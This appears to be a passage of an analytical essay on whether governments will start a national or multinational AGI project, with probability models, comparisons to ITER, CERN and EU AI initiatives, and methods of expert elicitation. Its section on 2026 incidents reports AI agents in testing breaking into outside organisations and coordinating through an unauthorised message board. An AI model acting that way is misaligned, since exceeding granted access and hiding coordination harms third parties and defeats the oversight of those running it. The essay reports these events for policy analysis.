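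**Will the capabilities be visible?** In August 2024, Kannegieter's *AI Timelines and National Security* questioned whether AGI was as close as Aschenbrenner assumed. AI has advanced a long way since then. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), drafted with an AI model's help, rates Aschenbrenner's forecast for AI's performance at knowledge work as on track and leaves open whether AGI will arrive by 2027. A better objection to his argument today is that officials can see the same capability and disagree about what it means.

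In December 2026, US agencies described the urgency of a threat to encryption differently. On December 2, the National Security Agency (NSA) said that leading AI companies had told it of discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems in current use, according to PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026). The NSA called this a "significant threat", while the White House's cyber office and the government's cybersecurity agency saw no "immediate and widespread threat", The Korea Times' *Big Tech sounds encryption alarm as AI fuels cryptosecurity fears* (2026) reports. Bitcoin still fell to a two-year low.

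**Will officials see an emergency?** Chessen and Martell rejected the idea of AGI as a "wonder weapon" that gives a decisive advantage just by existing. They expected it to be useful in countless fields and to most benefit the country that spread it most widely through its economy. Electricity is comparable. Every modern army depends on it, but governments never closed off the whole industry, because they could buy the power and keep only the weapon designs secret.

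AI differs from electricity in one way that supports Aschenbrenner's case. Training a leading model takes an enormous data centre, but a spy could steal the finished model as a file, so a government would have something specific to guard. The benefit of guarding it depends on how far behind competing models are. The scorecard's author put the best freely downloadable models three to six months behind the leading private ones in mid-2026, and concluded that locking up American models would delay others from getting the technology but not prevent it. A commenter replied that the gap was still wide enough to sustain the pressure for an arms race.

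Readers also disagreed about whether a race exists. Under *How did Leopold do* (2026), an evaluation that its author says an AI model mostly wrote, one commenter saw no evidence of an arms race. Another thought Chinese companies had become more competitive but saw little sign of an all-out push from the state. The American government hasn't acted as if it were in a race. Officials who believed that AI would soon decide the military balance would have had a strong reason to refuse to sell advanced chips to China, but in December 2025 the government agreed to let Nvidia sell one of its advanced chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 it had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

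*Against Aschenbrenner* objects that describing AI as a national security contest helps to create one. It draws on Nathan Sears, who argued that governments in the twentieth century failed to deal with threats to all of humanity because they kept putting national security first. A self-fulfilling prophecy of this kind makes a project more likely.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) supports Aschenbrenner's view that the private laboratories are inadequate, and claims that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. Even if that is right, the government may not have to run the research, since looser control may be enough. The CSIS article calls for a second Manhattan Project, but its proposals are for the Army to help build data centres and to send companies teams of counterintelligence and cyber specialists. It argues that AI needs a large network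 of firms more than it needs secluded scientists. The companies would still decide what to develop and when to stop, so the arrangement would not meet the usual test for a state-led project.

Aschenbrenner's own version of a government project isn't strict either. It relies on defence contracts, and in a footnote he calls it unprecedentedly privatised for a weapon of mass destruction. The two sides may therefore describe the same contracts differently, one as a government project and the other as a substitute for it.

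His point about the chain of command is harder to answer, because few people want a chief executive to control a military technology. But Gibbons notes that an American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and that some members of Congress want to limit that power. Moving AI from a company to the White House could also put it under one person's control. *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (IANS, 2026) reports that a bill in Congress would make certain AI companies transfer half of their equity to a public fund, and that the measure could face constitutional challenges. This would be a very different kind of control, because the public would own half of the companies without the government directing any project.

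The best objection to Aschenbrenner's 2028 deadline is that AI may advance faster than a state can organise. Roosevelt approved full-scale plants for the atomic bomb 34 months after Einstein's letter. The same interval starting in July 2026 would end in May 2029, after his deadline. By then, several companies and countries might have systems powerful enough to make a central project pointless. Aschenbrenner partly accepts this, since he says the government may not understand what is happening until AI is already improving itself very quickly.

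A government that acted late could still start a large project by seizing existing data centres, which takes much less time than building new ones. Such a project would resemble nationalisation more than the Apollo programme.

Aschenbrenner calls the project inevitable. But if each of the three premises has an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones hold, and the date has an 80% chance of being right if all three are true, then the chance that all four hold is 41%.

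### The 2026 incidents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack and communicated through an unauthorised message board. At the end of July, according to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests. The attack on Hugging Face is close to the demonstration Aschenbrenner had named two years before, though the target was not a power grid.

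The administration responded mainly with the voluntary accord of 29 September and the Super Intelligence Force of 4 October, which came 83 days after the attack ended. Kennedy took 43 days to announce a Moon landing. Trump put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of the Force, so he evidently sees a security side to AI. But the Force's announced work sounds more like a consultation than a crash programme, since it includes reaching out to consumers, religious organisations and public interest groups (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force' on AI*, 2026).

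Nothing since October has come closer to a project. On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own task force to coordinate AI investigations and prosecutions, according to The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The task force will be the department's point of contact with the Force and won't build anything.

Another trigger Aschenbrenner expected was the discovery of Chinese spies in America's AI laboratories. Lau and colleagues recount that, also in November, Nvidia's chief executive acknowledged a relationship with a woman whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. This was only a partial test, because Nvidia makes chips and isn't one of the laboratories. Members of both parties responded with investigations and a push for tighter export controls, and Congress already had several bills on chips to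 draw on.

The encryption warning of 2 December was the second technical shock in five months. The next day, administration officials met the six companies that had signed the accord and repeated that there was no immediate and widespread threat. The companies agreed to form internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The officials thus relied on the existing accord. Kingdon thought a policy window can close simply because officials feel they have dealt with the problem, and an accord with deadlines could have that effect.

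The midterm elections shifted the politics of AI mostly in favour of regulation. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, and voters passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The law firm expects the new Democratic majorities to press for safety rules for the most advanced models, but doubts that much can become law under a Republican president. Lau and colleagues list proposals to require incident reports and to let the government block the release of dangerous models. A Manhattan Project for AI would need many large data centres, so it would have to overcome the opposition to them that helped elect this Congress.

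These events clearly support Aschenbrenner's premise that frightening capabilities would become visible. They also give some support to his view of the laboratories, two of which lost control of their own systems during tests. They weaken his inference that a government takeover would follow, because officials who saw two leading companies fail asked those companies to improve their own controls. So far, the evidence goes most strongly against the claim about an emergency, given the chip approvals and the split over encryption.

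His deadline is still two years away, and Sputnik is a reason not to draw a conclusion too soon. If the Force becomes a permanent agency with a budget and a plan, the government could be much better prepared for a third shock.

### Putting numbers on a shock

A forecaster can separate the chance of a shock from the chance that a government responds to one. If *s* is the chance of a shock before the deadline, *a* the chance of a commitment after a shock and *b* the chance of a commitment without one, then

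*P* = *sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*.

In an invented example, the chance of a shock is 40%, and the chance of a commitment is 30% after a shock and 3% without one. The forecast is then 0.40 × 0.30 + 0.60 × 0.03 = 0.138, or about 14%, of which 12 percentage points come from the case where a shock happens.

The definition of a shock has to stay fixed. Suppose a forecaster relaxes it to include smaller incidents and now sees an 80% chance of a shock. Smaller incidents should be less likely to cause a commitment. If she still assumes a 30% chance of a commitment after a shock, her overall forecast rises from 14% to 25%, although she has learned nothing about the world. To keep the forecast at 14%, she would have to lower the 30% to about 16%.

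When a shock passes without a commitment, the 30% should fall, and it should fall less if more evidence supported it. If the estimate rests on evidence equivalent to *m* past shocks, one more shock without a commitment multiplies it by *m*/(*m* + 1), and two multiply it by *m*/(*m* + 2). The 40% and the 3% stay the same in the table.

| Past shocks behind the 30% | After one shock without a commitment | New forecast | After two | New forecast |
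|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27% | 13% | 25% | 12% |
| 5 | 25% | 12% | 21% | 10% |
| 2 | 20% | 10% | 15% | 8% |

The lower rows are more realistic. Sputnik, Gagarin's flight and the oil embargo are only three shocks, and none of them involved AI. Whether 2026 counts as one shock or two is a matter of judgement, because the December warning is only days old and the public doesn't know what the companies found.

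It is also too early to count the July attack as a complete failure to produce a commitment. If half of the commitments that follow a shock take more than five months, the chance of seeing none in the five months since the attack was 1 − 0.30 × ½, or 85%, even if the 30% estimate was exactly right. The estimate for the next shock should fall only to between 26% and 29%, depending on the evidence behind it. The chance that the July attack still leads to a commitment is 0.15/0.85, or 18%. On these invented numbers, a forecaster who gave a project a 14% chance before the attack should give it more than that today.

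## Commitments made by several governments together

In a joint project, each government has to approve its part, whereas President Kennedy needed only Congress to pay for Apollo. The rules differ between countries, so one government may need only a cabinet decision while another has to get a treaty through parliament. Opponents of the physics laboratory CERN even forced a referendum in Geneva, its future home, in June 1953, which the laboratory won by more than two to one.

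The partners also have to agree on the site, the cost shares and who is in charge. ITER is an experimental fusion reactor that seven members are building in southern France: the EU (as a single member), China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. The partners were deadlocked for about a year and a half between the French site and one in Japan. In June 2005 Japan accepted the French site. In return, it was promised a fifth of the staff posts, though it would pay only about a tenth of the cost, and European support for a Japanese director-general.

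Europe had some leverage because its ministers had said in late 2004 that they were ready to build ITER in France with whichever partners would join them. A group that can afford to go ahead alone makes a project more likely and puts pressure on the others. Such a group also complicates the forecast, because "ITER goes ahead" and "ITER goes ahead with Japan" are different events.

Joint commitments take longer to make, but they may also be harder to cancel once the governments have signed. The United States left ITER, the international fusion reactor, in the late 1990s, while the project was still a design study, and returned in 2003. The treaty that took effect in 2007 barred members from leaving for the first ten years, and none has left since, although the cost has multiplied. By contrast, Congress was able to cancel the Superconducting Super Collider, a US project, by itself. ITER is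 only one case, so this is weak evidence.

### From a proposal to a binding agreement

| Project | First proposal | Binding agreement | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroHPC supercomputers | April 2016, by the European Commission | September 2018, when EU governments adopted a regulation | 2.4 |
| Galileo navigation satellites | February 1999, by the Commission | May 2003, when members of the European Space Agency settled their shares | 4.3 |
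| CERN | December 1949, by the physicist Louis de Broglie | September 1954, when the convention took effect | 4.8 |
| ITER | November 1985, by Mikhail Gorbachev to President Reagan | October 2007, when the treaty took effect | 21.9 |
| Square Kilometre Array radio telescope | September 1993, when astronomers formed a working group | January 2021, when the convention took effect | 27.3 |

The waits in the five cases range from about two and a half years to 27, with a median just under five. That median depends on which date counts as the commitment to Galileo. The 2003 agreement covered only the system's development, and the partners expected private companies to pay for much of the rest. After that plan collapsed, the EU passed a law in July 2008 to fund the whole system itself. Counting to 2008 raises both Galileo's wait and the median to 9.4 years.

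Much of the wait for ITER was for engineering. Its partners didn't finish the reactor's design until 2001, so the politics after that took about six years. An AI project could move faster because companies already know how to build large data centres. EuroHPC had this advantage, since it mostly buys the kinds of machines that manufacturers already sell. The EU, its member states and private companies fund it together, according to the Council of the EU's copy of a Commission plan for AI. EuroHPC also didn't need a new treaty, because the governments adopted one regulation together under existing EU law instead of each ratifying an agreement at home.

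The table includes only proposals that succeeded. Physicists finished the design of the International Linear Collider, a proposed successor to CERN's largest machine, in 2013 and hoped that Japan would host it. Six years later Japan's government still wasn't ready to commit. Proposals like this have no commitment date, so any average of waiting times leaves them out. Three of the five projects in the table (60%) had a binding agreement within five years. If five other proposals had failed over the same period, a new proposal's chance of succeeding within five years would be three in ten, or 30%.

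### How many governments have to approve

Suppose that seven governments each have a 90% chance of approving a project and that their decisions are independent. The chance that all seven approve is 0.9⁷, or 48%. If any five are enough, the chance is

0.9⁷ + 7 × 0.9⁶ × 0.1 + 21 × 0.9⁵ × 0.1² = 0.478 + 0.372 + 0.124 = 97%.

The three terms are the probabilities that no government refuses, that exactly one refuses and that exactly two refuse. There are seven ways to choose one government to refuse and 21 ways to choose two.

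The approval rule can therefore matter more than how keen the governments are. Raising each government's chance from 90% to 95% lifts the chance of unanimity only to 70%, still far below 97%.

Treaties often require a minimum number of ratifications and name some countries that must be among them. Seven countries signed the Square Kilometre Array's convention in March 2019. Five had to ratify it, including the three host countries, Australia, South Africa and the United Kingdom. If each country independently has a 90% chance of ratifying, the chance that all three hosts do is 73%. At least two of the other four almost certainly would, so the overall chance is also about 73%.

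CERN's convention could take effect only after at least seven of its twelve signatories had ratified it. These had to include Switzerland, and their contributions had to cover at least 75% of the budget. Because of the budget requirement, the convention could not take effect until France and West Germany ratified it in September 1954. A month earlier, the French parliament had rejected a treaty to create a joint European army. That treaty needed ratification by all six of its signatories, and four had already ratified it.

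Governments don't decide independently. A recession or war may turn several against a project at once, and American pressure or a shared fear of China could persuade several to approve it. In each row below, every government still has a 90% chance of approving, and only the relationship between their decisions changes.

| How the decisions are related | All seven approve | At least five approve |
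|---|---|---|
| Independent | 48% | 97% |
| Shared political climate | 80% | 85% |
| All seven always decide alike | 90% | 90% |
| Never more than one refusal | 30% | 100% |

The second row assumes an 80% chance of a good climate, in which every government approves, and a 20% chance of a bad one, in which each has a 50% chance of approving. Five approvals out of seven are unlikely in the bad climate, so requiring only five protects the project less than it seemed to. Shared influences make unanimity more likely than it would be if governments decided independently, but they make a lower threshold less likely to be met.

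The last row shows the opposite relationship. If the partners are competing for a single site, a decision that satisfies one may lead another to refuse. Each government has a 10% chance of refusing, and no two refuse together, so the chance that one of them refuses is 70%. Unanimity is then less likely than under independence, but a project that can proceed without one partner is safe. Most negotiations probably involve both a shared climate and some rivalry over the site or the contracts.

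A joint project can also get money from fewer governments than helped design it. Nineteen EU states designed an industrial AI project that Germany coordinates, but only 11 planned to give companies state aid and to start submitting their plans to the Commission in September 2026, according to Income Magazine's *Comisia Europeană salută elaborarea primului proiect important de interes european comun*. The Commission still has to check those plans against its rules. A forecaster who expected all 19 to contribute money would have been wrong at the planning stage.

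### The European Future AI Initiative

On 2 December 2026, seven EU states announced the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). Its founders, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland, are working with the European Commission. The Élysée's communiqué, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), describes a plan to create a research laboratory by pooling public computing capacity and private investment.

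The French presidency put the resources for the first phase at more than €1 billion, of which private partners are to provide €800 million over five years, according to the news site Libnanews. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* calls the whole sum "initial funding", but it includes computing time and engineering help from the companies, and the communiqué doesn't specify how much cash the laboratory will receive. Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży* attributes the private contribution to just two companies, the American chipmaker AMD and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of a German retail group. Libnanews lists them only as two of the founding partners, which is probably safer because the communiqué doesn't break down the contribution by company.

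| Part of the plan | Position on 2 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| €800 million from companies | Declared as an initial commitment, partly in kind |
| 100 million hours a year of public computing, for five years | The seven governments are studying it |
| A public consortium to pool the computing | In preparation. Each state must follow its national procedures, and the Commission will examine the application |
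| A non-profit laboratory | Still to be founded, with the consortium as its shareholder |
| Start of operations | Planned for the second quarter of 2027 |

EFAI is still at the announcement step. None of the published terms appears to bind any of the seven governments to pay for anything. The companies' pledges are firmer than the states' offer of computing time, but without published contracts, outsiders cannot tell whether a company could withdraw.

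The public computing could be the most valuable part. The hours are for graphics processors, the chips that train most AI systems, and 100 million hours a year is equivalent to about 11,400 processors running day and night. Elon Musk's company xAI had about 100,000 such processors in a single data centre in 2024. At an assumed price of €2 an hour, five years of the public computing would be worth €1 billion, more than all the private contributions. According to Libnanews, the usefulness of the hours will depend on the machines and on whether the laboratory can use enough of them at once. Thousands of processors spread across seven countries would suit many small experiments better than one large training run.

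EFAI's founders chose the legal form of a European digital infrastructure consortium (EDIC), which should save time because it needs no new treaty. An EDIC does need at least three member states and a decision by the Commission. Governments have already used this form for the Digital Commons EDIC, which NL Digital Government describes as a way to develop shared open-source software and reduce dependence on non-European infrastructure.

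A low minimum number of founders makes it much more likely that a consortium will exist on time. Suppose each founder has an 80% chance of finishing its national procedures by the end of June 2027, independently of the others. The chance that all seven finish is 21%, while the chance that at least three do is more than 99%. The real figure for three is lower, because the governments share a political climate and the Commission also has to approve. Even if three finish, they might be small contributors without enough computing to make the laboratory worthwhile. France will also elect a new president in the quarter when EFAI is due to start, and Emmanuel Macron, who announced it, can't run again.

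The idea had already changed once. The Commission's plans in October 2025 included a Frontier AI Initiative, apparently EFAI's forerunner. MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* reported that it was to be a non-profit, world-leading laboratory, with AI agents among its early priorities. The December plan emphasises models of the physical world, new learning methods, simulation and tools for science. If EFAI started in the second quarter of 2027, it would have gone from the 2025 plans to operations in under two years, less time than any project in the table of precedents took to reach a binding agreement.

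Each additional partner would add resources but would also have to approve the project. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, suggested including Canadian, Swiss and British partners in the Frontier AI Initiative, and argued for protecting the laboratory from commercial pressure and US-China rivalry. EFAI is open to other states, and its organisers plan to name more contributors when operations begin.

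Forecasters also need to check which countries signed which document. At the same summit in Paris, leaders of six countries and eight companies signed a separate pledge to speed up AI in Europe, according to CursDeGuvernare's *8 companii europene din Franța, Germania și Țările de Jos*. Finland, France, Germany and the Netherlands signed the pledge and are also in EFAI. Croatia and Sweden signed only the pledge, while Italy, Luxembourg and Poland are only in EFAI. Either document could count in a forecasting question about whether "European leaders" had committed to a joint AI project.

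EFAI would not meet any of the usual definitions of a Manhattan Project. Even if the whole €1 billion were cash and spent evenly over five years, it would be about 0.001% of the EU's GDP a year. CERN spends more than €1 billion every year.

### InvestAI and the gigafactories

On 11 February 2025, at another Paris summit, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen launched a much larger EU initiative, InvestAI, to mobilise €200 billion for AI. This included a €20 billion fund to finance four "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training AI models. The European Office of Cyprus' *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* gives both sums.

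Most of the €200 billion was never public money. In her speech that day, von der Leyen, in *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, welcomed a pledge of €150 billion from investors and companies in a separate initiative. That left €50 billion for the EU to find. (The pledge at the December 2026 summit also mentions €150 billion, but there it is the companies' estimate of how much their projects could add to the European economy each year.)

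| Date | What happened to the gigafactories |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | The Commission promises four, with a €20 billion fund |
| December 2025 | The Commission and the European Investment Bank agree to work together on financing |
| January 2026 | EU governments amend the EuroHPC regulation to make room for gigafactories |
| 30 July 2026 | A call opens for up to seven, with a planned total of €30 billion |
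| Mid-2028 | The Commission's target for operation |

Governments have legislated for the gigafactories and put them out to tender, but nobody appears to have won an award by early December 2026. Only about €1 billion of the €30 billion (about 3%) was committed when the call opened, according to Stan's *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (2026). The call opened seventeen months after the promise. Meeting the target date given in Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) would leave less than two years from the call to choose the winners, sign the contracts and build the centres.

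The number of sites has grown while the price of each has stayed about the same. *La coordination européenne de l’IA* (Demur, 2025), a set of slides from December 2025, lists four or five gigafactories at about €4–5 billion each. Seven for €30 billion would average €4.3 billion each. A 2025 forecast that the EU would build "the gigafactories" could now be judged against any of three totals.

Before the call, companies and other would-be builders submitted proposals worth more than €230 billion over three to five years, according to Agence Europe, nearly eight times the planned total. These expressions of interest cost little to submit and are not binding. The total may reflect how much public money the bidders hoped to get more than how much of their own they would spend. The Commission also wants the majority owners to be European, which could rule out some of the richest bidders.

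If the EU and its partners spent the whole €30 billion, that would be about 0.16% of one year's EU GDP, enough to pass the loose 0.1% rule for a megaproject if it were a single programme. But seven separately owned centres, each usable without the others, look more like seven projects. Because private companies are supposed to provide much of the money and own the centres, governments would have only limited control over the AI models trained there.

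EFAI has named its partners and plans a single laboratory with its own management, but it is small and its founders haven't settled the public contribution. The gigafactories are large enough to matter and have a legal basis, but they lack most of the money. It is more likely that EFAI will begin some kind of research by the end of 2027 than that all seven gigafactories will be running by mid-2028.

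### What people mean by a "CERN for AI"

Von der Leyen described InvestAI's partnership as "akin to a CERN for AI" in the European Commission's announcement (2025). RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) identifies five concepts behind the phrase and finds no consistent view of the organisation's form, function or purpose. A prediction that there will be a "CERN for AI" by 2030 could therefore refer to at least five different events.

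Europe's recent projects show how much the choice matters. The meanings in this table come from those projects and from CERN's history, and they don't correspond to RAND's five.

| What "CERN for AI" could mean | Closest example | Has it happened? |
|---|---|---|
| Support for scientists who use AI | RAISE, an EU scheme | Yes, on a small scale |
| Large computing centres that many users share | The gigafactories | Not yet |
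| One laboratory that hires researchers and chooses projects | EFAI | Announced |
| An organisation with its own treaty and compulsory contributions | None | No |

RAISE began as a pilot with €107 million from the EU's research budget, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *Commission launches 'Resource for AI Science in Europe'*. Companies and foundations have since pledged access to models, computing and data. CERN is also taking part. The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* reports that CERN and the French company Mistral AI will develop what they call the largest AI model in physics. Even with CERN involved, few of the people who asked for a "CERN for AI" would accept RAISE as one.

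RAND's paper proposes judging each concept with Porter's five forces, a business strategy tool that examines an organisation's existing and potential competitors, substitutes for its product, and the bargaining power of its suppliers and customers. CERN faced little of this pressure because no company wanted to build a giant accelerator and sell the results. A joint AI laboratory would compete with companies for researchers and would probably depend on American chips. EFAI avoids some of that competition by choosing research whose commercial use is too distant for many investors, but one of its founding partners is an American chipmaker.

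That choice should make EFAI easier for governments to approve, because it threatens no national AI company and doesn't require anyone to hand over a finished system. Governments planning a joint project to build AGI would have to agree on who controlled the result and who could use it, possibly for military purposes. Each of seven governments might have a 90% chance of approving a research laboratory but only a 50% chance of approving a joint AGI project. If their decisions were independent, the chance of all seven approving would be 48% for the laboratory and less than 1% for the AGI project, and the chance of at least five approving would be 97% for the laboratory and 23% for the AGI project.

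## Eliciting probabilities from experts

A figure like a 90% chance that Poland approves a joint AI laboratory has to come from someone's judgement, because there is no approval rate to look up. So do the chance that a crisis leads to a commitment and the weight that megaprojects deserve as a reference class. Forecasters often get such figures through expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from people who know the subject.

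A structured procedure matters because in an ordinary meeting the most senior person may speak first and the others may go along. *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts* (Hanea, Hemming and Nane, 2021) reviews the main procedures and finds that all of them start with private estimates from several people. It also reports that neither credentials nor colleagues' recommendations correlate with how well someone judges uncertain facts, so organisers do better to choose people for varied knowledge than for eminence. Five to twelve people are usually enough. In a smaller group one odd answer can distort the average, and in a larger one each extra person adds very little.

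### Four procedures

In the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s, the experts never meet. An organiser sends everyone the same questions, collects the answers and sends back an anonymous summary, often with the reasons people gave. Everyone answers again, and the cycle repeats. In an early exercise, RAND asked seven experts how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cripple American weapons production. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, but over five rounds their answers came much closer together. No one knows whether the later answers were more accurate, because no such attack took place.

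Delphi's anonymity stops a forceful person from dominating, but it also stops experts from questioning each other directly. The organiser also has to decide when to stop the rounds. Studies have treated anything from 51% to 80% agreement as a consensus, according to a task force on health decisions (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024, *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*). The European Food Safety Authority's version avoids this problem by fixing the number of rounds and averaging the final answers. The evidence for Delphi is fairly good on questions with checkable answers. In a 1999 review by Gene Rowe and George Wright, Delphi groups beat a simple average of separate estimates in twelve studies, lost in two and tied in two.

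The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) lets experts discuss a question but keeps their estimates anonymous. Hemming's *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation* describes the steps. Experts first investigate the question alone and give an estimate. The organiser shows everyone the results, and a facilitator leads a discussion. The experts then give a second estimate, and the organiser combines these mathematically, so the experts don't have to agree. Organisers ask for the lowest and highest plausible values before the best estimate, so that experts don't fix on one number and build a narrow range around it.

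In the largest test described here, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018, *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*) randomly assigned 76 people to eight groups. The groups estimated 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef, and the researchers scored the estimates once the outcomes were known. From this and similar experiments, Hanea and colleagues concluded that discussion can improve individual judgements and usually improves the group's. The answers to all 14 reef questions became known during the study, which makes them much easier to learn from than a question about 2035.

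The classical model, developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, gives experts influence according to how well they answer test questions from their own field. The organiser knows the answers to these questions or will soon learn them. Experts answer them alongside the real questions, usually giving a median for each quantity and a range that they think has a 90% chance of containing the true value. In a study of antibiotic resistance that Soares and colleagues describe, experts answered ten test questions about past rates of the same kind of resistance they were to project.

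Hanea and Nane's *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model* explains how to weight each expert by multiplying two scores. The calibration score measures how well the true values fit the expert's ranges, and the information score is higher for narrower ranges. An expert whose calibration score falls below a cut-off usually gets a weight of zero.

Suppose two experts each answer ten test questions. One true value falls outside the careful expert's ranges, and the rest split about evenly around her medians. Six fall outside the overconfident expert's ranges, three on each side. The calibration score is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would fit the answers at least this badly. The careful expert scores 0.68 and the overconfident one 0.002. Even if the overconfident expert's information score is twice as high, the careful expert gets about 190 times as much weight.

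Overconfidence is common among experts. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert elicitation*, found that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 applications of the classical model were statistically accurate. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) found that earned weights did better than equal weights in 32 of the 33 studies, but this comparison favored earned weights because it scored them on the same questions used to set them. When they set the weights with some of the test questions and scored them on the others, earned weights still did better in 26 of the 33.

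Asking experts for ranges may improve forecasts more than weighting experts by performance. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) used data from 530 experts and 580 test questions. The simplest method combined the experts' medians and ignored their ranges. Combining their full distributions with equal weights and then taking the median improved predictions by 46% over that method. Weighting experts by performance as well raised the improvement to 65%.

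The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) produces one probability distribution for the whole group. Each expert first works alone with a facilitator. The group then sees the individual answers, discusses why they differ and tries to agree on a shared distribution. If they can't agree, the facilitator asks what a rational impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion. Doctors have used SHELF to estimate how long patients with a blood cancer would survive after a new treatment, starting from a graph of the short-term results.

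The discussion helps when each expert knows a different part of the problem, but it takes time and a skilled facilitator. A group that works towards agreement may also sound more certain than its members are. There is less evidence for SHELF than for the other procedures. Hanea and colleagues knew of only one study that had checked its accuracy, by Williams, Wilson and Wilson in 2020. In that study the group's judgement was better than any of its members' first estimates, but the group had only three members.

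| | Contact between experts | Where the final figure comes from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Anonymous summaries | Repeated private answers, averaged or close to agreement | Little chance to question reasoning |
| IDEA | Anonymous estimates, then discussion | Second private estimates, usually averaged | People may stick to their first number |
| Cooke's model | None needed | Private answers, weighted by test results | Needs good test questions |
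| SHELF | Full discussion | A distribution that the group accepts | Can hide disagreement |

As of 2021, nobody had compared Cooke's model, IDEA and SHELF in an experiment large enough to show which is best. For a political question, the choice depends largely on whether the organiser can find test questions.

### Why political test questions are scarce

A test question is useful only if doing well on it predicts doing well on the real question. Hanea and colleagues therefore wanted test questions to have the same format as the real ones and require the same kind of thinking. A doctor who estimates survival after one treatment can be tested on the results of similar treatments, but there is no equivalent test for an expert on government AI projects. The few American megaprojects are famous, so a question about whether Congress finished the Superconducting Super Collider would test memory,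 and questions about future projects may not have an answer for a decade.

Most political questions of this kind also have a yes-or-no answer, which reveals less about an expert's calibration than a quantity does. An expert who gave a 30% chance to something that happened might be badly calibrated or just unlucky, and it takes many such questions to tell which. Cooke designed a version of his model for the probabilities of events, but people have rarely used it.

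Questions about budgets are a partial solution. In early December 2026, an organiser could ask experts how much money the final spending law for fiscal year 2027 will give the Department of Energy's Office of Science. The answer will be a number and should be known within months. Ten questions like that would identify people who understand appropriations. But a president who wanted an AI project badly enough might bypass Congress, and researchers know little about how well forecasting skill in one subject carries over to a neighbouring subject.

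Soares and colleagues warned that weighting experts by their performance on test questions can also give the most influence to those who are well informed but biased. A former Pentagon official might do very well on questions about defence budgets and still overestimate the chance that the Pentagon will run an AI project. There are similarly few tests for forecasters of AI itself. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mainly by language models under human direction, lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

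Without test questions, the organiser usually gives everyone the same weight and still has to choose a formula.

### Three experts and one number

Suppose three experts put the chance of a national AI project by 2030 at 5%, 20% and 60%. The ordinary average is 85/3, or 28%. Another common rule works with odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The experts' odds are 0.053, 0.25 and 1.5. Multiplying them and taking the cube root gives their geometric mean:

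(0.053 × 0.25 × 1.5)^(1/3) = 0.27.

Converting back to a probability gives 0.27/1.27, or 21%. The same answers have produced two forecasts seven percentage points apart.

| Rule | Forecasts of 5%, 20% and 60% | Forecasts of 0.1%, 20% and 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 28% | 27% |
| Median | 20% | 20% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 21% | 7% |

The last column shows how much one very sceptical expert can pull down the geometric mean, because the odds at 5% are about 50 times the odds at 0.1%. The pooled forecast should fall a long way only if the sceptic has a good reason to be so sure, and not if she simply typed a small number to mean "unlikely". A forecast of exactly zero would make the pooled forecast zero whatever the other two experts thought, so anyone using this rule has to exclude zeros or replace them.

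People who defend the average often think of the experts as holding rival theories, one of which is roughly right. If each theory is equally likely to be right, the average is the correct probability. The average's Brier score is also never worse than the experts' average score. If the project happens, the pooled 28% scores 0.51, while the three experts score 0.57 on average.

If each expert's probabilities for five forms of project sum to that expert's probability of any project, the average probabilities for the five forms will also sum to the average probability of any project. The geometric mean of odds generally doesn't preserve this sum, which is inconvenient when the organiser wants both a total and its parts.

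The case for the geometric mean of odds is strongest when new evidence is likely to arrive. Suppose the three experts see a report that doubles everyone's odds. Their forecasts become 10%, 33% and 75%, which average 39%. But doubling the odds of their old average, 28%, gives 44%. The ordinary average therefore depends on whether the forecasts are pooled before or after the report, while the geometric mean is 35% in either order.

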